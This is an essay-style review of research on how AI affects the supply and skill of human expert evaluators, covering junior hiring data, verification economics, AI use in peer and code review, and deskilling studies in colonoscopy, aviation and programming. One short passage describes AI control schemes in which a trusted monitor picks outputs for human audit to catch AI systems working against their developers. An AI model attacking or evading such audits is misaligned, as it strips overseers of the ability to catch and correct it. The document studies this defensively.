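During the pandemic, young workers' employment grew faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and by mid-2020 the difference was 13 points above its level in 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 points came later and are harder to explain as a return to normal, especially since the decline continued after interest rates peaked.

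Other researchers give AI a smaller role. Among the studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. Peter John Lambert and Y. Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They attribute the disagreement to the data, because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

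The ADP firms may also be unusual. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers for 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. In a similar comparison using the ADP payroll data for the same years, the gap was 13.2 points.

The breakdown by industry is more useful than the total to anyone who depends on expert evaluators. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, with a gap of 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a small gap and the survey shows young workers in exposed occupations doing much better than the rest. A recent change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of this difference. Still, the evidence that fewer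 young people are starting careers is considerably stronger for software and finance than for medicine.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their findings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that no single study, including their own, is definitive on AI's effects. A fair reading of the evidence is that some kinds of office work have become harder to enter and AI is a plausible cause, but nobody has yet measured how much it has contributed.

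### Whether technology firms have halved graduate hiring

Al-Dahle writes that major technology companies have cut their hiring of new graduates by half since 2019. The figure almost certainly comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. SignalFire (2025) wrote that new graduates accounted for 7% of hires at large technology companies, "with new hires down 25% from 2023 and over 50%" from 2019. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Dramatically Decreasing Entry-Level Hiring at Big Tech Companies* reports that the firm tracks the careers of more than 650 million people on LinkedIn.

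That sentence could mean that either the number of graduates hired or their share of all hires halved. Fortune (2025) reported a fall in hiring at the 15 largest companies, while Semafor's *Tech companies are hiring fewer early career workers, report says* (2025) reported a fall in the share. Fortune also puts the share before the pandemic at 15%. A drop from 15% to 7% is a fall of 53%, which fits Semafor's reading.

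The difference matters because total hiring fell too. According to a Northeastern University article, SignalFire's next report found that 12 large technology companies had cut new-graduate and entry-level hiring by about 65% since 2019 and all hiring by 25%. If a company makes 25% fewer hires and graduates' share of them drops from 15% to 7%, it hires 65% fewer graduates. That matches the reported cut, though this may be partly coincidence because the two reports cover different years and companies. Still, Al-Dahle's claim now looks too mild for these companies.

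The fall is weaker as evidence about AI because its baseline predates ChatGPT by three years, so it also reflects any effects of the pandemic and tighter budgets. SignalFire (2026) mentions budgets alongside AI, and rejects the idea that coding assistants have gutted the engineering profession. Engineering hiring at the 12 companies was down only 11% from 2019, and early-stage startups hired 7% more engineers than in 2019, even as they cut entry-level hiring by about 76%. Firms still want engineers, but they want ones trained elsewhere. The 12 companies employ only a small part of the profession, and graduates they turn away may learn the job elsewhere, though evidently not at startups.

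### The cost of doing work and the cost of checking it

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu propose a theory of why firms might behave this way. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and stored knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because verification takes human time and experience.

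Suppose a junior lawyer drafts a contract for $400 and a senior lawyer checks it for $100. The client's contract costs $500 to produce, a fifth of it for checking. If a model drafts the contract for $4, the total falls to $104. If drafting then becomes a hundred times cheaper again, the total falls only to $100.04. Nearly all the remaining cost is the check, so the firm can save more only by checking less. That is tempting if the client, and not the firm, would bear the cost of a missed error. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that competition will push firms into deploying work that no one has verified, and they sort tasks into four zones accordingly:

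| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As automation gets cheaper, tasks move up from the bottom row. Code with thorough tests would move into the safe zone, while a legal strategy that takes years to play out would move into the risky one.

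In the model, people build up a stock of expertise through routine work, so the $400 junior was also learning while drafting. A firm that automates the drafting saves $396 but stops producing senior lawyers, a loss it doesn't record. This problem is called the Missing Junior Loop. A firm has little reason to fix it alone, because a junior it trains at its own expense can leave for a competitor.

The Codifier's Curse affects existing experts, whose corrections help automate their own jobs. Selling their knowledge is still rational for each of them, since the model will probably learn it from someone else if they refuse. Valdes-Dapena gave the Wall Street Journal much the same reason for continuing. The journalist Josh Dzieza, quoted by Longreads, observes that each such job lasts only until machines can mimic the skill, while a person needs years to develop a new skill.

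Several of these steps are assumptions. The widening gap between what AI can do and what people can check follows from the premise that the effort needed to automate a task falls faster than the effort needed to check the result. That premise holds for contract clauses, but in mathematics proof checkers have made verification much easier. Rubrics have also made checking easier in fields without a mechanical check, although less reliably.

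The Missing Junior Loop rests on the assumption that people need routine work to become experts. Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves suggest that beginners could instead practise on simulated cases generated by AI and master the job sooner. If that works, new experts could still be trained after routine work is automated.

The payroll data do not yet show the Codifier's Curse. If experts' knowledge were already passing into models fast enough to replace them, employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations should be falling, and it is not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results fit the Missing Junior Loop better, since they show weak hiring of beginners and steady demand for experienced workers. But the results cover only employment, and it will take years to learn whether hiring fewer young workers now means fewer experts later.

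### From fewer beginners to fewer experts

A fall in the number of people entering a profession would reduce the number of experts only slowly. In a profession with 100 experts, where 4% leave each year and beginners need eight years to qualify, four people must qualify each year to keep the number steady. If entry fell by 19% and stayed there, the number qualifying would not drop until eight years later.

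For eight years nothing changes, because the people who qualify in that time had already started. From then on, 3.24 people qualify each year instead of four. The number of experts $n$ years after the first smaller group was due to qualify is

$$E_n = 81 + 19 \times 0.96^n$$

If 4% of a pool of 100 experts leave each year and entry falls to 3.24 a year, 99.2 experts remain after one year and 93.6 after ten. The pool eventually levels off at 81, where departures equal arrivals. It takes about 17 years to fall halfway, to 90.5.

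The result depends on how far entry into the profession falls. The 19% figure is only a stand-in for that, because it measures a gap in how many young people have jobs, not a fall in how many start a profession. The next table therefore shows other values. The 9% row is close to the payroll gap after allowing for education. The 50% row uses a prediction that Entrepreneur attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The 65% row assumes that a whole profession cuts back as sharply as the 12 technology companies.

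| Fall in entry | Experts after 8 years | Experts after 18 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 100 | 97.0 | 91 |
| 19% | 100 | 93.6 | 81 |
| 50% | 100 | 83.2 | 50 |
| 65% | 100 | 78.2 | 35 |

Losing existing experts would have a much quicker effect. If entry stayed the same but 8% of experts left each year instead of 4%, a group of 100 would shrink to about 76 in eight years. An AI developer that wants an early warning should therefore track how many experienced people leave a profession as well as how many beginners join it.

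The example assumes that all experts are equally able, although some will lose skill without practice. It also fixes training time at eight years, but simulated practice might shorten it, and juniors might need longer if they learn less from work that AI has mostly done. It assumes that no laid-off experts move into evaluation. The largest omission is probably demand, which can change much faster than the supply of experts. Mercor's revenue doubled in four months, while the number of experts in the example takes 18 years to fall by 6%.

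Developers need only a small part of any profession. Mercor pays out $4 million a day, which at $50 an hour buys about 80,000 hours of work, the equivalent of 10,000 people working full time across many occupations. Even if the legal profession shrank by 6%, developers willing to outbid law firms could still easily hire lawyers. A shortage would appear first in narrow specialities, where a few dozen people can judge the work, and among the firms and hospitals that need the same experts to check their own AI's work every day.

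AI is also advancing faster than a shortage of new experts would develop. The gap in young people's hiring opened after 2022, so with eight years of training, the first smaller group of experts would arrive in about 2031. Amodei's 2025 prediction about entry-level jobs has a deadline of 2030. In February 2026, Catalini, Hui and Wu expected AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. Even if that took twice as long as their upper estimate, it would happen by early 2030, before the number of new experts in the example started to fall.

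If such forecasts are right, the number of experts in 2031 will matter less than whether any experts can still judge the models' work. The missing beginners matter most if the forecasts are wrong and AI in the 2030s has replaced junior staff but still makes mistakes that a senior would catch. Professions would then need people whom they should have started training in the 2020s. If they waited for the shortage to appear before training more, recovery would be slow. For example, if entry fell by 19% and firms restored it only after eight years, the number of experts would keep falling for another eight years, to 94.7, before recovering.

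## What automated review and research do to the supply of evaluators

A researcher who reviews a paper supplies a judgement and gets practice at judging. Doing research gives similar practice, because someone whose own experiments have failed knows what to look for in other people's. If AI takes over part of this work, a profession may get more judgements now but train fewer people to make them later.

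### Execution and evaluation

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes execution, producing a first version of something, from evaluation, judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. Execution can be difficult, as in complex surgery, and evaluation can be routine, as in checking a document against a fixed standard.

Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task statements in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, on a scale from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution). Four people then scored 200 of the statements without seeing the model's scores. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the people's average. Any two people's scores for the same statement differed by about 24 points on average, so the score for a single task is rough. By this measure, programmers and mathematicians do relatively more execution, while underwriters and financial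 examiners do relatively more evaluation.

Gan predicts that cheap AI execution will immediately increase the amount of work to check, while the number of people who can check it stays the same. Gan also predicts a later effect, the Missing Junior Loop, but describes it as an untested hypothesis because the beginners concerned have not yet reached senior positions.

### Peer review at ICLR

The early effect is easiest to see in machine learning, where conferences publish their numbers. According to Gan and Gan, submissions to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, from 7,262 to 11,603. The list of reviewers more than doubled, from 8,950 to 18,325. At four reviews per paper, the average load fell from 3.2 reviews per reviewer to 2.5.

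ICLR found so many reviewers partly by requiring each submission to have an author who would review. The rule didn't cover area chairs, who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. Their number grew by only 31.9%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. A conference can add reviewers quickly by requiring authors to review, but it seems to have more trouble finding people to reconcile conflicting reviews.

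The number of reviews at ICLR rose from 4,764 in 2019 to 75,859 in 2026. Gan found that the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and that reviewers' self-rated confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale between 2019 and 2026. Most of this drop in confidence came by the 2023 conference, too early for ChatGPT to explain it. Confidence may also be a poor guide to review quality, since an earlier study of computer science reviewing found no correlation between the two.

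The new rule may help train reviewers, because thousands more authors now practise reviewing. But Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* that reviewers have little formal training and rarely receive structured feedback on their reviews.

### How much of the reviewing AI does

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that Pangram, a company that makes AI-text detectors, classified 43% of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely human-written and 21% as entirely AI-generated. It classified the rest as human reviews that AI had edited, mostly lightly. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with another on reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers. Pangram's classified 24% of these reviews as AI-generated and the other only 5%, though both found signs of AI in more than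 half.

The disputed figure matters most for training reviewers. A reviewer who uses AI to correct grammar still practises judging, but one who submits an AI-generated review doesn't. If the sample is typical, between 3,800 and 18,200 of that year's reviews gave no reviewer practice in judging.

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conference's rules on AI affect its decisions. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, they randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper.

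The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores differed by 0.01 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

This doesn't rule out that AI influences reviewers, because many broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using one in a forbidden way. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. The policy therefore changed how only about one in eight reviews was written.

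For 940 papers with reviewers under both policies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores was −0.07 to 0.07. If any difference came entirely from one review in eight, AI could still have raised or lowered each of those reviews' scores by about half a point. Kim and colleagues also measured review quality by area chairs' ratings, so they can't tell whether the criticisms were correct.

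Human reviewers set a low standard for AI to match. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which each of 22,977 papers received a labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to generate and cost less than $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated them above human reviews on six of nine criteria, by the widest margin for finding technical errors, but thought they focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own.

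Of the committee members who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review had found a concern a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. These answers are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but they suggest that AI and people miss different things. To benefit from both, a conference needs to keep people who can catch what AI misses.

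### Whether reviewers learn from AI feedback

AI can comment on a review instead of writing it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this at ICLR 2025. For a random half of the reviews, an AI system looked for comments that were vague or unprofessional, or that asked about something already in the submission, and suggested improvements to the reviewer.

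Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews, all from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions, with the originals. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The feedback had no statistically significant effect on which papers the conference accepted.

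Two of the revisions show why better reviews don't prove that reviewers learned anything. One reviewer had called an assumption strong without explaining the problem. When the feedback asked for details, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that went beyond the assumption and suggested what the authors could add. Another reviewer copied two questions from the feedback word for word. Both revisions made the reviews more useful to the authors, but only the first reviewer had to think further about the paper.

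To measure whether reviewers learn, a conference would have to compare the same people's unaided reviews a year later. Thakkar and colleagues kept no identifying information about reviewers, and the same person could receive feedback on one review but not on another. NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to assign reviewers, separately for each paper, to work alone, with an open-ended AI assistant, or with a guided one. This design is sensible for comparing reviews, but it can't show how a year of working with AI affects a reviewer.

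Beginners can also learn from one another. *The ICSE 2026 Shadow PC* (2026) describes a training programme for new reviewers at a software engineering conference. Each trainee reviewed three papers, critiqued all the reviews written by two other trainees, and could revise their own reviews after two trainees had critiqued them. The organisers chose this design because the trainees wrote more than 350 reviews, too many for mentors to comment on individually. The trainees got more feedback than most reviewers ever do, though beginners may overlook the same flaws as one another.

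*Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) suggests that AI reviews could show beginners what experienced reviewers look for. In its tests, however, the more experienced evaluators saw a closer match between the AI's concerns and those of human reviewers. Beginners may therefore be least able to tell which of an AI's criticisms are sound. Chen, Zhong and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with ReviewFlow, an AI tool for novice reviewers. It helped them write better-organised reviews that covered more, but they struggled to turn its prompts into substantive criticism.

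### Code review when AI writes the code

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it enters the project. The author learns from the comments, and the reviewer learns from seeing how someone else solved the problem.

AI now writes many of these changes. Anthropic says Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, according to the survey of self-improving AI by Chen and colleagues. The amount of extra reviewing also depends on whether AI increases the total number of changes. Suppose ten programmers used to write 100 changes a week, and each change took half an hour to review, for a total of 50 hours. If they write as much as before and AI adds four changes for each of theirs, they have 500 changes to review. That takes 250 hours, or 25 hours each, which is more than half the working week. If the total instead stays at 100, they still spend 50 hours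 reviewing but write only 20 changes themselves, so they lose most of their practice at writing code.

Automated tests can absorb some of the extra work. In Gan's model, the share of work that someone or something checks is

$$m + (1-m)\,c$$

where $m$ is the share that software can check and $c$ is the fraction of the rest that people have time for. If software checks 20% and people have time for half of the rest, the total is 60%. If the volume doubles and the reviewers' time doesn't, it falls to 40%. At five times the volume, it falls to 28%. Better tests would raise $m$, but METR's finding that maintainers would reject many changes that pass the tests is a reason not to expect tests to replace reviewers.

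Each review may also take longer. Gan and Gan cite interviews with developers which found that code written by AI agents can be difficult to check, and that overseeing an agent also involves planning and monitoring its work.

The loss of training could be harder to notice than the extra hours. When a maintainer explains to a newcomer why a change is unsafe, the newcomer gets a little closer to being able to maintain the project. But if AI wrote the change, the newcomer can paste the explanation into the model and submit the next version without understanding either, so the maintainer spends the same time without training anyone.

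Newcomers can practise by reviewing code changes made by AI instead. They would see far more code than they could write, but to learn from this they would need to find out which of their judgments were wrong. Failed tests reveal some mistakes immediately. Others, such as a design that is hard to extend, may take months to show, and by then the newcomer may have forgotten why the change seemed acceptable.

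### Refereeing machine-checked proofs

Referees still have to judge a proof's formal statement and its importance after Lean has accepted it, but they no longer have to search it for gaps. That could be a relief, since Gan's figures show that ICLR reviewers are less confident about papers based on proofs than about papers based on benchmarks. The difference grew after 2023, but it had been growing since 2018.

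Experts are only moderately good at predicting which results will matter, at least in machine learning. For ICLR papers from 2019 to 2023, Gan found a rank correlation of about 0.55 between review scores and later citations, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure was almost the same for papers based on proofs and papers based on benchmarks. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, and a high score can bring citations by getting a paper accepted.

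Machine checking gives mathematicians more time for these judgements, but it could also reduce the practice that prepares people to make them. Someone who has spent months failing to prove a theorem usually knows which assumption makes it difficult, and would probably notice if a formal statement left it out or made it too strong. A student who has only read finished proofs might miss the error.

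### AI research and the people who check it

In the essay containing the 80% figure, Anthropic says that models are far along in carrying out AI research, but that choosing which problems matter is still a bottleneck. The figure is therefore weak evidence that AI can replace the people who evaluate research, because much of the code may be excellent but written for projects that were not worth doing.

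Researchers learn to choose projects partly by seeing earlier ones fail. Chen and colleagues' survey describes automated research systems with "scientific amnesia", meaning that their results improve from one campaign to the next but they don't accumulate knowledge about methods. People who read only the final results may not accumulate that knowledge either.

Chen and colleagues report that automated researchers also produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. Gan and Gan suggest measuring how well people check such work by planting errors in analyses known to be sound. The error might be a wrong sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that has leaked into the training data.

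Some safety plans depend on this skill. In AI control, a field that tries to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their developers, a weaker but trusted model chooses which outputs people should audit. Gan and Gan point out that such plans assume an audit will reveal an attack. If the auditors lose skill, a plan can become less safe even if its monitor and number of audits stay the same.

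An AI judge needs testing too, because its accuracy may vary with the subject or stated purpose of the research. A developer could randomly assign each of a set of faulty papers one of two descriptions of its purpose, then compare how many faults the judge catches under each. If the judge catches 80% under one description and 70% under the other, the developer would need about 290 papers per description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

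It also helps to have people who have done such research themselves. If an AI researcher reports failure, the task may have been too hard. To suspect anything else, a person has to recognise that an abandoned solution was working or that an obstacle wasn't real.

### More time for experts, less practice for beginners

Gan's paper is itself an example of how automation can free an expert for harder judgements. Claude derived and checked algebra, wrote the code for the data and estimates, and edited the draft. Gan checked all the output. An experienced economist can check such work and spend the time saved interpreting the estimates. A doctoral student who has never written such code might approve the same output without noticing a mistake.

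Of the ICML reviewers who used a language model, 76% said it saved time, 38% felt more engaged in reviewing, and 9% felt less engaged. These reviewers had chosen to use AI, often against the rules, so their answers may be more favourable than other reviewers' would be.

If AI speeds up writing papers as well as reviewing them, reviewers may use the time they save to review more papers at the same depth instead of making harder judgements. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and reviewers who admitted doubtful uses of AI often blamed their workload.

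Employment figures don't establish whether AI is moving people into work that relies on judgement. Gan found that office occupations involving more evaluation grew faster between 2019 and 2025, which is consistent with such a shift. But occupations involving more execution had been growing more slowly since at least 2012, with no clear change after 2022, so the cause may have little to do with AI.

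The two sides of the argument are mostly about different people, since automation frees experts who already have good judgement but takes practice away from beginners who have yet to acquire it. For some years, a profession's experts could therefore evaluate more work than ever while its beginners fall behind.

Counting senior evaluators would not show whether this is happening. As Gan points out, hiring fewer beginners eventually means fewer seniors, regardless of what people learn from routine work. If practice produces judgement, each new senior should also be a worse judge than today's seniors, even in fields where the number of seniors holds steady.

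A conference could look for such a decline by inserting similar flaws into a few test papers each year and recording how often first-time reviewers find them without AI. The flaws would have to be easier to spot than the one that only one review in 79 caught, because a detection rate that low could hardly fall further.

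## Keeping evaluators skilled when AI does the routine work

Yearly tests with planted flaws would take a long time to show whether people who start out with AI become worse judges. Experiments on learning are quicker because they can compare, in about an hour, people who learn a task with AI and people who learn the same task without it.

### Learning a programming library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 Python programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding faults, all of which reviewers of AI-written code need.

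The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin put it at 17%). They weren't significantly faster on average, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The score gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors during the tasks and having to fix them themselves.

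Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
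| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check or fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with. Still, it is encouraging that five of the people who learned well had let the AI write code. Unlike those who learned little, they also asked it to explain the code.

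### Good work with AI, weak work without it

Larger experiments also found that AI can improve people's work without improving their skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave ChatGPT to some of 573 consultants for data science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants with ChatGPT did better on the tasks than the control group, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it.

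Unaided performance can even get worse after people use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. These trials were too short to show a lasting loss of skill, but an evaluator who gives up early will miss the errors that take longest to find.

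The design of the AI tool also affects whether people keep their skills. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. A chatbot that would give answers raised practice scores by 48%, but its users later scored 17% lower in an exam than students who had practised without AI. An AI tutor designed to make students work through the problems raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. Tsipursky also mentions a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI's help.

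In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked AI for help more often when it was easier to get. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, although people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

An employer can't tell from AI-assisted work who is learning. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website where nothing stops people from using AI. The study linked these users to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds letting in people who add AI to their practice and keeping out people who use it instead of practising. Ordinary workplaces have no such contest. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points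 out that the data that companies collect on AI use reveal much more about how people apply their existing skills than about whether they are forming new ones.

### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

These experiments mostly involve people doing tasks that are new to them. The best-known evidence about experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI was on only some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

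In the three months before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors might have been paying less attention on days without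 it rather than losing any ability.

The study is also harder to interpret because, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Detection was below the earlier rate both with and without AI, which could mean that the patients or working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that such trials may overstate AI's benefit, because the doctors in them become worse at the unaided procedures used for comparison.

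*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) later tested for the effect in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterward, which was not significantly different from the starting rate.

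The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would help little in an organisation whose evaluators use an AI judge every day, since their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

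AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who first learned with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

### What happens to pilots' skills

Airlines have had longer to notice that automation can erode skills. Gan and Gan review the research on airline pilots, including a simulator study in which pilots who relied on automation retained the manual skills of hand-flying better than the mental ones. Evaluators' work is almost entirely mental, so the poorer retention of mental skills is a concern for them.

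Another study tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. The pilots were not randomly assigned to practise, and good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a senior evaluator with 20 years' experience remains good at a task that software has done for the last three years.

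### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Reviewers can lose skill even when their managers aren't careless. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation whose reviewers work with an automated checker that sometimes fails. The managers foresee the decline in skill and bear the full loss from every missed error, but they still let it happen.

The first step concerns what extra skill is worth. Suppose training would raise the reviewers' unaided d′, their ability to tell good work from bad, from 1.5 to 1.8. By Gan and Gan's formula, with false alarms held at 5%, the training has these effects:

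| Checker | Extra errors caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None, because it has failed | 120 |
| Weak (d′ of 1.5 by itself) | 75 |
| Very good (d′ of 4 by itself) | 1 |

The very good checker leaves the reviewers almost nothing to catch, so their training hardly matters until it fails.

In the second step, the organisation decides how much skill to pay for. Practice is expensive because people are slower than the software when they do the work by hand. The organisation therefore pays for practice and training only up to the point where a little more would cost as much as the errors it prevents. With a better checker, it reaches that point with less practice and training.

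The third step is skill decay. In the simulation, reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it, so less effort leaves them with less skill. If the checker fails after working for a long time, the organisation has only that reduced skill to rely on until its reviewers can retrain.

Gan and Gan ran the simulation with three checkers:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
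|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with made-up parameters, and no real organisation has recorded such a drop. They show that sensible decisions could produce the pattern, but not how often this happens or how large the drop would be. Gan and Gan also note that some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by finding evidence that only an expert can interpret. If a checker worked this way, improving it would be a reason to train people more.

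Even in the model, the best checker is worth having. The combined expected cost of errors and upkeep is 0.701 units per period with the best checker, compared with 1.835 with the weakest. Over a long run of good and bad periods, an organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with the weakest. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker.

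The organisation could also keep the best checker and require reviewers to remain able to catch at least half the errors without it. This requirement raises the cost by 0.106 to 0.807, which is still less than half the cost with the weakest checker. It therefore makes sense to use a good checker and spend some of the savings on keeping people in practice.

In a training programme, the checker is often an AI judge, which can keep returning scores after it has become unreliable. Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker regularly on fresh cases from current work. The organisation can then treat a drop in the checker's d′ as the signal to rely on people instead.

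### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation may plan to retrain its reviewers if the checker fails, but retraining takes time. In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers need 1 unit of skill to meet the organisation's target, and they lose 10% of their skill each period. New training first helps four periods after the failure, so their existing skill must last through the moment of failure and the next three periods.

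| Periods since the failure | Starting with 1 | Starting with 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1 |

The starting stock comes from dividing the requirement by the share that survives:

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} = 1.372$$

Skill here is measured in d′ squared, so having 37% more skill doesn't mean catching 37% more errors. Suppose the target is to catch 90% of errors with 5% false alarms. Given the figures in Gan and Gan's simulation for what untrained people can do, reviewers who start at exactly 90% would catch about 81% three periods later. To still catch 90% by then, they would need to start at about 96%.

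The required starting stock is sensitive to how quickly skill is lost. Gan and Gan count departures as lost skill. If a rival also hires away a tenth of the reviewers each period, only 81% of the skill survives from one period to the next, and the required starting stock rises to 1.88. If new training helped after two periods instead of four, 1.11 would be enough even with no trainees on the way, and any due to qualify during the gap would reduce the requirement further. This calculation ignores the skill that reviewers may maintain by checking work by hand during the failure.

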